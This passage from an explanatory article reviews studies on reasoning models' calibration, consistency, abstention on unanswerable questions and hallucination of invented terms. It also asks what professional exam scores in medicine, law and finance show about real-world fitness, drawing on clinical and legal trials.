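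Yoon and colleagues also stopped the models at different points in their reasoning and asked how confident they were. The reasoning models became steadily better calibrated as they reasoned further, while the chat models showed no such trend. Removing the exploration and backtracking from the reasoning made calibration worse. Chat models became better calibrated when the prompt included examples of this kind of reasoning, so the benefit seems to come from the reasoning itself. If so, the orthopaedic study may have removed what would have most helped o3's calibration when it asked for the model's confidence without its reasoning.

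### Being right every time

A model that handles the same kind of task repeatedly needs to be right each time. If it is right with probability p on each attempt, and its errors are independent, the probability that all k attempts are right is pᵏ. At 95% accuracy, the chance of four right answers in a row is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. Pass@k, by contrast, requires only one success in k attempts.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applied this stricter standard to tasks that most people find easy. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The 544 prompts form 136 families of four. Each family has one original prompt and three variations in wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam'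 Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

The top five of 18 models got 96% to 98% of prompts right on a single try. When they had to be right consistently on all four prompts in a family, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4% (GPT-6.2 Astra). Some drop is expected because a model with 97% accuracy and independent errors would get all four right only 89% of the time. Weaker models dropped much further. One scored 18.6% on this strict measure, despite scoring above 98% on the lenient measure that allows four chances.

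Real errors are seldom independent. A model that cannot read stylized lettering might fail all four versions of the neon-sign prompt, which would count as one failed family, whereas four errors spread across different families would count as four. The failure rates are also weak evidence about everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original prompt only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries.

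Extra reasoning helped much more on text and symbolic tasks than on images, and visual tasks accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Longer reasoning can catch a mistake in counting or logic, but it is less able to correct a misread image because every later step starts from the misreading.

Models that look equally capable can also differ in consistency. In Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), models answered 161 questions about scientific images three times each, and a question counted only if all three answers were right. Gemini 4 Carbon came first with 103 questions, or 64%. Many models solved a similar number of questions at least once, but the leaders repeated their correct answers far more often.

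Neither test compares a reasoning model with a matched chat model. Dragoi and colleagues came closer in the experiment described earlier. They measured one model before and after reinforcement learning and found it much more consistent on mathematics afterwards.

### Questions that have no answer

Exams rarely include questions without an answer, so a model can reach a top score without ever declining to answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some have a false premise or no known answer. Others leave out essential information. For example, an owner asks how much of a drug to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram but does not mention the dog's weight. The mathematics and science questions are problems from tests such as GSM8K and GPQA Diamond, with the information before the final question deleted.

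Reasoning training made two models abstain on a smaller share of unanswerable questions, with an average drop of 24% from the chat models they were built from. One was a Llama model trained on R1's output, which was compared with Llama 3.3 70B, and the other was s1.1, which was compared with Qwen2.5 32B. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, where the training had made the models more accurate on ordinary questions. The models often invented a missing detail and then solved the resulting problem.

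Longer reasoning did not fix this. As s1.1's reasoning limit rose from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy improved, but its abstention stayed level on one set of mathematics problems and fell on another. Results for o1 at different effort settings were mixed. The 24% figure comes from only two pairs of models, and a small language model identified the abstentions, matching human labels 88% of the time.

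Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, tested abstention with more than 60,000 concepts that do not exist. A program made them by recombining parts of real names, which produced terms such as "entermolecule chemistry", and discarded any that appeared in a very large collection of text. A model that gives information about one of these has made it up, so the hallucination rate is simply the share of replies in which the model does not abstain. These are some of the rates for invented terms, with an average over questions about existence, meaning, date and place:

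| Model | Type | "Does it exist?" | "What does it mean?" | Average of four kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | Reasoning | 4% | 55% | 47% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | Reasoning | 2% | 41% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | Reasoning | 9% | 67% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 3% | 35% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Chat | 6% | 11% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chat | 14% | 26% | 11% |
| Mistral 7B | Chat | 30% | 55% | 40% |
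| Gemma 3 12B | Chat | 33% | 87% | 69% |

The table only loosely supports Jung and Gonen's conclusion that reasoning models hallucinate more than others. Gemma 3, a chat model, has the highest rate, and they group Gemini 2.5 Pro with the proprietary models instead of the reasoning models. None of the reasoning models has a matched chat counterpart in the test. Some of the low rates may also reflect general caution, since the models that most often declined to answer about invented concepts tended to decline more on real ones.

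The reasoning models usually recognized that a term did not exist when asked about its existence, but they went wrong when the question assumed it existed. In GPT-OSS-20B, the average rate of this error fell as effort rose from low to medium, from 47% to 29% on terms and from 51% to 42% on invented names of events, works and places. But Jung and Gonen could count only the replies that reached a final answer, and at medium effort the model often ran out of tokens first. If this happened mainly on the terms the model handled worst, the true improvement is smaller.

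### Why training discourages "I don't know"

Reinforcement learning with checkable answers usually rewards only right answers, so declining to answer gets the same reward as a wrong answer. In the earlier example of 16 attempts with 4 right, an honest "I don't know" would have had the same advantage as a confident error, about −0.6, and the update would have made the model less likely to say "I don't know".

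Ravikumar sets out a standard rule for when answering pays. A model that maximizes its expected reward should answer only if its chance of being right is above:

(reward for declining − reward for a wrong answer) ÷ (reward for a right answer − reward for a wrong answer)

If a right answer scores 1 point and a wrong answer or declining scores 0, the confidence threshold for answering is zero, so guessing is always worthwhile. The threshold rises to 50% if a wrong answer loses 1 point and to 67% if it loses 2. Most leaderboards use the same scoring as training, with no penalty for wrong answers. On a four-option test such as MMLU, a blind guess earns a quarter of a point on average and declining earns nothing.

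Kirichenko and colleagues found direct support for this explanation in Tülu 3, a model whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. The early stages, which used example replies and preferences between replies, tended to improve abstention on most kinds of question. Abstention then got worse after the last stage, reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. Ravikumar also cites an experiment in which such training on GSM8K made models more likely to call tools they did not have, even though the training problems involved no tools. Models seem to carry the habit of always producing an answer over to problems unlike those they were trained on.

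The explanation does not mean that every reasoning model declines less. Ravikumar reprints results for SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, in which OpenAI's early reasoning models declined more often than its chat models:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% |
| o1-mini | 8.1% | 63.4% | 28.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.6% | 90.5% | 0.9% |

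The two small models have almost the same accuracy, but o1-mini gave far fewer wrong answers because it declined more questions, which an ordinary score doesn't show. These questions have answers, so declining means that the model detected a gap in its own knowledge, not a fault in the question. OpenAI may also have trained for this behavior separately. Even so, if each wrong answer lost 1 point, all four models would score below zero, lower than a program that declined every question.

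### Doubt that does not reach the answer

Reasoning models were better calibrated in Yoon and colleagues' study but worse at abstaining in Kirichenko and colleagues' study. The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. Yoon and colleagues asked models for a confidence level on questions that had answers, while Kirichenko and colleagues tested whether models would object to faulty questions unprompted. A model can give a useful estimate of its uncertainty when asked and still answer a question it should have objected to.

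Several studies support this account. Kirichenko and colleagues found more expressions of doubt in the reasoning models' working than in their final answers, which were still definite. The BAAI FlagEval Team's *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) describes the same mismatch, to varying degrees, in all the reasoning models tested on its newly collected questions. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but fail to abstain on the unsolvable ones.

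Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026), in *TRAPSBench*, tested how far a simple instruction can close this gap. They made 1,404 pairs of simulated physics videos and questions. In one half of each pair the outcome is clear, and in the other it is impossible to know, for example because a wall hides the collision. Models answered once with an ordinary prompt and once with a prompt that told them to say "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient:

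| Model | Abstained, ordinary prompt | Abstained, with instruction | Wrongly declined, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking on | 49% | 78% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off | 34% | 63% | 3% |
| Qwen3-VL, thinking version | 29% | 74% | 6% |
| Qwen3-VL, chat version | 38% | 66% | 3% |
| GPT-5, high effort | 10% | 57% | 1% |
| GPT-5, medium effort | 9% | 57% | 2% |

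Thinking helped Gemini abstain but made Qwen worse at it under the ordinary prompt, while extra effort barely affected GPT-5. With the instruction, Qwen's thinking version outperformed its chat version. The thinking version's earlier deficit therefore came at least partly from a tendency to answer anyway, rather than from failing to detect that evidence was missing.

A program can also use the written working to decide when a model should decline. Gourabathina, Padhi and colleagues (2026), in *Answering the Wrong Question*, describe a method called Trace Inversion, which needs no further training:

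1. Save the model's working on a question.
2. Ask a model to reconstruct the question from the working alone.
3. Compare the reconstruction with the original, and decline if they differ too much.

If a user left the one-in-400 figure out of the genetics problem and the model assumed a figure, the reconstructed question would contain a number the user never gave. Across four models and nine datasets, the method made more correct decisions about when to answer than the best of five alternatives in 33 of 36 cases. For a Qwen model trained on R1's output, it raised the average share of correct decisions from 60% to 73%. More than a quarter of the decisions were still wrong, and the method adds several steps to each question.

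Other researchers change the training. Ravikumar lists several recent methods, including TruthRL and AbstainR1, that reward right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, so that declining can earn a higher reward than a bad guess. It is difficult to make a model decline only when it should. In *TRAPSBench*, the instruction to admit ignorance raised abstention in Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model, from 43% to 76% on the unanswerable videos. It also raised abstention from 3% to 26% on questions the model could have answered.

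## Do exam scores show that a model is fit for medicine, law or finance?

A model could score highly on a professional exam, state its confidence accurately and still be bad at the job. Whether an exam score supports a judgment about practice depends on the exam's construct validity, the degree to which it measures what people take it to measure.

### What a score means for a person and for a model

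A licensing exam tests only some of the skills a doctor needs, but it works because people who pass usually have the others too. Candidates for Japan's exam have finished six years of medical training, so those who know which drug to give can usually also tell when a patient is getting worse and when to call a colleague. A language model learned the same facts mostly from text, so a right answer about the drug is much weaker evidence that the model has these other skills.

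Even for people, the exam is only one requirement. Spain's specialty exams rank candidates for places in further training, so even the top scorers go on to years of supervised training. The CFA charter requires relevant work experience as well as three exam passes. The models that did well on CFA practice questions in Patel and colleagues' study matched only part of what the charter requires.

García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues (2026), in *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models*, use a framework from the measurement theorist Kane, who breaks the argument from a score to a decision into four steps:

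1. **Scoring.** The mark reflects how many answers were right.
2. **Generalization.** The candidate would do about as well on another paper of the same kind.
3. **Extrapolation.** People or models that do well on such papers also do well at work.
4. **Decision.** The work is good enough for a particular use, such as advising patients without supervision.

Exam studies of models usually establish the first step. The second needs repeated runs and fresh questions, and the third needs evidence from practice. Of the 56 medical tests for models that *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2025) reviews, 57% reported results from a single run, and 45% did not address how scores relate to clinical performance.

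### Whether models and people find the same questions hard

García-Hidalgo and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 at low, medium and high effort and three sizes of Claude 4.5 on Spain's January 2026 exams in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy, which had 839 valid questions in total. They used a neutral prompt and an "expert" prompt with each, and ran each of the 12 configurations once.

GPT-5.2 at high effort with the neutral prompt scored highest, with 94.8% right. On the medical exam paper it missed one question out of 203, while the average candidate scored 65.3%.

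The researchers then compared how hard each question was for people and for models, using the share of candidates and the share of the 12 model configurations that answered it correctly. Across the 828 questions with complete data, the correlation was 0.40, where 1 would mean that both groups ranked the questions in the same order of difficulty.

Some of this weak agreement comes from the high scores. All 12 configurations were correct on the same 80.7% of questions, so those questions tie for easiest and the models' results give only a rough ranking of difficulty. To allow for this, the researchers simulated models that are uniformly stronger than people, but the same questions are hardest for them as for people. With the same ceiling, such models would have a correlation of about 0.63. They would also all correctly answer about 51 of the questions that most candidates missed, compared with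 147 for the real models.

A person who answers the hard questions can almost always answer the easy ones, so examiners can learn a good deal from a few hard questions. That inference is less safe for a model that does not find the same questions hard as people do. This caused no obvious trouble on these exams, since there was no question that at least 80% of candidates got right and most of the configurations got wrong. But these were all exam questions, and the leading models in Kelly and colleagues' study failed some tasks that most people find easy.

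The result is also limited because the 12 configurations come from only four models and two companies, and the simulation rules out only one explanation in which people and models share a scale of difficulty.

### What a ceiling does to the gap

The same study shows how little room a modern exam leaves for reasoning to make a difference:

| GPT-5.2 effort | Right answers out of 839, neutral prompt | Right answers out of 839, expert prompt |
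|---|---|---|
| Low | 787 (93.8%) | 787 (93.8%) |
| Medium | 789 (94.0%) | 790 (94.2%) |
| High | 795 (94.8%) | 791 (94.3%) |

The model answered eight more questions correctly at high effort than at low effort with one prompt, and four more with the other. García-Hidalgo and colleagues ran each combination only once, so they could not tell such differences from chance. The model still reasons at low effort, so the table compares settings of a reasoning model and includes no chat model.

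Some of the questions that models still miss have doubtful answers. On the psychology exam, expert teachers agreed with the official key on only 88.1% of the questions. A score above 88.1% may partly reflect agreement with a disputed key.

Japan's medical licensing exam is a second case. Liu, Okuhara and colleagues (2026), in *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, gave four models 793 questions from the 2019 and 2025 exams, with reasoning turned on where it was optional. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97.2%, GPT-5 96.3%, Claude Opus 4.1 96.1% and Grok 4 95.6%. No two models' scores differed by a statistically significant amount. However, the researchers analyzed the scores as if each model had answered different questions, and a paired test might have found a significant difference between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.

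They did not include a chat model, but GPT-4o had scored 89.2% on another year's paper in their earlier work. Gemini scored 8 points higher, out of a possible 10.8. The difference looks much larger when measured by errors, because Gemini made about a quarter as many. When scores are close to 100%, the error rate is more informative for people affected by the mistakes.

An error rate still counts all mistakes equally, but the Japanese exam treats some as more serious. About ten of its questions include "taboo" options, and a candidate who picks more than three of these fails, whatever the total score. All four models passed.

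Liu and colleagues also conclude that the models are nearly perfect on general medical knowledge and make most of their mistakes on clinical questions. Their own counts don't support this. The two papers contain 300 general and 493 clinical questions, but the researchers divided by 293 and 497:

| Model | General, as published | Clinical, as published | General, corrected | Clinical, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
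| GPT-5 | 99.0% | 95.4% | 96.7% | 96.1% |
| Grok 4 | 99.0% | 94.2% | 96.7% | 94.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.6% | 95.8% | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6% | 97.0% | 96.3% | 97.8% |

With the correct totals, two of the models did slightly better on the clinical questions. The exam therefore provides no evidence of a weakness in clinical reasoning, and any such weakness would have to be found with other kinds of test.

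### Reasoning models on clinical work

The best-known study of this kind favors reasoning models. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, took 76 real cases from the emergency department of a Boston hospital. OpenAI's o1, the chat model GPT-4o and two senior physicians each listed possible diagnoses at three points in the patient's stay, using the text of the health record. Two other physicians graded the lists without knowing who or what had written them. They could rarely guess. These are the shares of cases in which the list contained the right diagnosis or one very close to it:

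| Point in the patient's stay | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival (triage) | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| First examination by a doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

o1 did as well as or better than GPT-4o at every point. This is the fairest of the study's comparisons between a reasoning model and a chat model, because both saw the same records and had the same blinded graders.

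In the other experiments, Brodeur and colleagues set o1-preview against scores that the older GPT-4 had earned in earlier studies:

| Task | o1-preview | GPT-4 | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing 70 difficult published cases | 88.6% | 72.9% | Yes |
| Explaining the reasoning on 20 teaching cases, in four stages | 78 of 80 perfect | 47 of 80 perfect | Yes |
| Choosing next steps in five cases (median) | 89% | 42% | Yes |
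| Diagnosing six unpublished cases (median) | 97% | 92% | No |

GPT-4 is a much older model, so these gaps have the same weakness as those in most exam studies. The critic allenlimd objects in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* that the marking scheme behind the 47-point gap on next steps adds up points for 22 items and takes none away for wrong or needless tests. A model that lists everything would score well, but in a hospital it would send patients for tests they don't need.

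The last row is weak evidence either way. With six cases, the margin of error runs from a 19-point lead for GPT-4 to a 28-point lead for o1-preview, and GPT-4's score of 92% left little room for improvement. o1-preview was also not clearly better than GPT-4 or the doctors at listing "cannot-miss" diagnoses, the dangerous conditions a doctor has to consider early. That may be the study's most important result for safety.

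The preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), described the model as superhuman in every experiment. The published article dropped "superhuman" and called the emergency experiment a proof of concept. Emergency doctors often have to decide how urgent a case is and where to send the patient, which is a different task from naming the disease.

A test of judgment under uncertainty gave a less favorable result. In a script concordance test, the examinee reads a case and a possible diagnosis or treatment, receives one new fact, and says how much it changes the likelihood of that diagnosis or treatment. A panel of experts answers the same questions, and each answer usually earns credit according to how many experts chose it. If six out of ten experts say "slightly more likely", three say "no change" and one says "much more likely", those answers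 earn 1, 0.5 and 0.17 points respectively.

In the preprint *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, McCoy and colleagues describe collecting 750 such questions. According to PcMed Project's summary of the published results, *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, o3 scored highest, at 67.8%. GPT-4o scored 63.9%, ahead of three other reasoning models: o1-preview (58.2%), DeepSeek-R1 (55.5%) and a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro (52.1%). No model reached the level of senior residents or attending physicians.

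The reasoning models lost points by choosing extreme answers too often, including when the new fact should have changed nothing. This resembles their tendency to give definite answers to questions that have no definite answer. The scoring does penalize anyone who is more decisive than the panel, even if the panel is wrong. But o1-preview beat GPT-4o comfortably on ordinary exams and trailed it here by almost 6 points, so a lead on ordinary exams does not guarantee a lead on this kind of test.

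Radiology offers a more direct look at what happens between the classroom and the clinic. *A Bilingual Benchmark for Evaluating Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models* compares two pairs of models on teaching cases and on real ones. The figures are the reasoning model's lead in the benchmark's own score, on which the best result here was 1.14:

| Cases and material | Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking over Gemini 2 Flash | o3 over GPT-4o |
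|---|---|---|
| Teaching cases, written history only | +0.09 | +0.05 |
| Teaching cases, with key images | +0.11 | +0.33 |
| Real cases, written history only | +0.02 | +0.05 |
| Real cases, with key images | −0.03 | +0.02 |
| Real cases, with the scan at 2 frames per second | −0.08 | −0.01 |

From the written history alone, o3's lead was the same on teaching cases and real ones. Its large advantage with images on teaching cases disappeared on real ones. Teaching images may be clearer than everyday ones, or the newer models may have been trained on similar cases. Someone who chose o3 for its results on teaching cases would have gained almost nothing on real cases.

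Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, tested 21 models on 29 written cases. The models were weakest at listing possible diagnoses and choosing tests. They were better at naming the final diagnosis once they had complete information, a task closer to answering an exam question. According to Mass General Brigham's *AI Chatbot Lacks Clinical Reasoning*, GPT-5 and Grok 4 tied for the highest score, 78%, on a measure that combines five kinds of task, and Gemini 1.5 Flash had the lowest, 64%. Reasoning models did better than the others, though *LLMs Fall Short on Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, a trade summary, calls the improvement incremental.

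This is consistent with Brodeur and colleagues' finding that o1's lead over doctors was widest at triage, when information is scarcest. Both o1 and the doctors were least accurate at that stage, but the doctors' accuracy dropped more.

Reasoning models have a clearer advantage in some routine work. In *Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Breast Ultrasound Report Processing*, open reasoning models averaged 43% at detecting basic errors in reports, against 32% for non-reasoning models, and 43% against 22% at spotting non-standard terms. The two groups are not matched pairs, and the reasoning models are still far too unreliable to check reports alone.

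### When a person uses the model

Most of these studies grade the model's own answer. In practice, someone has to give the model the facts, read its reply and decide what to do, and much can go wrong in those steps.

The six unpublished cases in Brodeur and colleagues' study came from *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a randomized trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024). GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%. Doctors who could consult it scored 76%, hardly better than the 74% of doctors with conventional resources. On the five cases about next steps, doctors with GPT-4 scored 41% and GPT-4 alone scored 42%, so doctors do not always lose the benefit of a strong model. When they do, replacing it with one that scores 97% may change little, because the model's accuracy was not what limited the doctors' scores.

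Bean and colleagues found a similar loss in a trial where members of the public using chat models identified medical conditions far less well than the models did alone. A reasoning model might help more if it asked for missing details, but Kirichenko and colleagues' results on incomplete questions give some reason for doubt. A fair test would repeat the trial with one group using a chat model and another using a reasoning model.

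Lawyers have a randomized trial in which people worked with a reasoning model. Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, had upper-level law students complete six realistic tasks with o1-preview, with Vincent AI (a legal tool that looks up sources) or with no AI. LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI* (2025) gives the figures from the working paper, which covered 127 students:

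| Outcome | o1-preview | Vincent AI |
|---|---|---|
| Quality gain, in four of the six tasks | 10% to 28% | 8% to 15% |
| Time saved, in five of the six tasks | 12% to 28% | 14% to 37% |
| Invented material in the finished work | 11 cases | 3 cases |

The work improved mainly in clarity, organization and professionalism, although o1-preview also deepened the legal analysis in three tasks. The evidence was mixed on whether either tool made the work more accurate. Because an exam score measures only accuracy, it would not have predicted the main benefit or the invented material.

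The trial had no group using a chat model, so it can't show what reasoning added. Schwarcz and colleagues contrast their results with an earlier trial of GPT-4 by Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024), *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, in which students worked much faster but quality improved only slightly and inconsistently. Reasoning could explain the difference, but so could a newer model or students having had another year or two to get used to such tools.

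### What exams are still good for

Studies of practice also have serious weaknesses. They are small, with five or six cases in some of the comparisons above, and they depend on expert graders who often disagree. In the emergency experiment, the two physicians gave the same score only 54% of the time, while the two people who marked the Japanese exam agreed on every answer.

Exams are also cheap to run, and they put many models on one scale. A new exam paper comes out every year, which makes it less likely that models have already seen the questions in training. The four models in Liu and colleagues' study did about as well on the 2025 paper as on the 2019 one, and the official answers to the 2025 paper came out after the models' training data ended.

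Exam scores are most useful for screening out weak models. A model that does not know which drugs interact is unlikely to advise patients well, so a low score is good evidence against it, provided the testers let it reason. In earlier work, GPT-3.5 scored about 51% on the Spanish medical exam, which was enough to show that it was not ready, without a clinical trial. A high score is much weaker evidence that a model is fit. Once a dozen configurations all score between 85% and 95%, the exam offers little more help in choosing among them.

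### What to ask for beyond a score

Brodeur and colleagues call for prospective trials, which follow real patients while doctors use the model, and for monitoring safety, efficiency and cost as well as diagnostic accuracy. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025) proposes that every medical test for models come with explicit claims about what its scores mean, and that hospital systems check those claims against evidence. Both proposals address Kane's third step, from exam performance to performance at work.

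In law, courts already hold users responsible for false citations that a model produces. Dahl and Martínez (2025), in *Bye-bye, Bluebook?*, quote a ruling that courts "do not, and should not, make allowances" for a party who cites fake authorities. They also describe a lawyer at a leading firm who gave a chatbot the correct title, year and link for a source and asked it only to format the citation. The chatbot returned a wrong title and wrong authors, an error that no bar exam score would have predicted, and the lawyer filed the citation with the court.

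Dahl and Martínez tested models on 914 tasks that use the American legal citation format. In the 2026 version of the study, six leading models without reasoning got between 22.7% and 51.3% exactly right. They also ran GPT-5.6 Sol in its reasoning mode, and the results were similar. Accuracy reached 85.5% when a model only picked out the parts of the citation and an ordinary program applied the formatting rules. For work with fixed rules, the choice between a reasoning model and a chat model may matter less than the software used with the model.

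The researchers ran most of their tests without reasoning to save time and money, and a hospital or law firm faces the same choice. Extra working is worth buying if:

gain in accuracy × cost of an error > extra cost of each answer

If GPT-5.2's eight-question gain on the Spanish exams were real, high effort would prevent about one error per 105 answers. If high effort added a hypothetical 10 cents per answer, each prevented error would cost about $10.50. That is very little for a decision about a drug dose, but probably too much for sorting routine letters. Delay also matters, and it grew with effort in the Spanish study. A few more seconds hardly matter when a lawyer is waiting for a memo, but they add up in a long conversation with a patient. Claude Haiku 4.5 typically replied in about 1.6 seconds and got 85% of the questions right, so an organization that needs quick replies may have to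 accept more errors or have a person check the answers.
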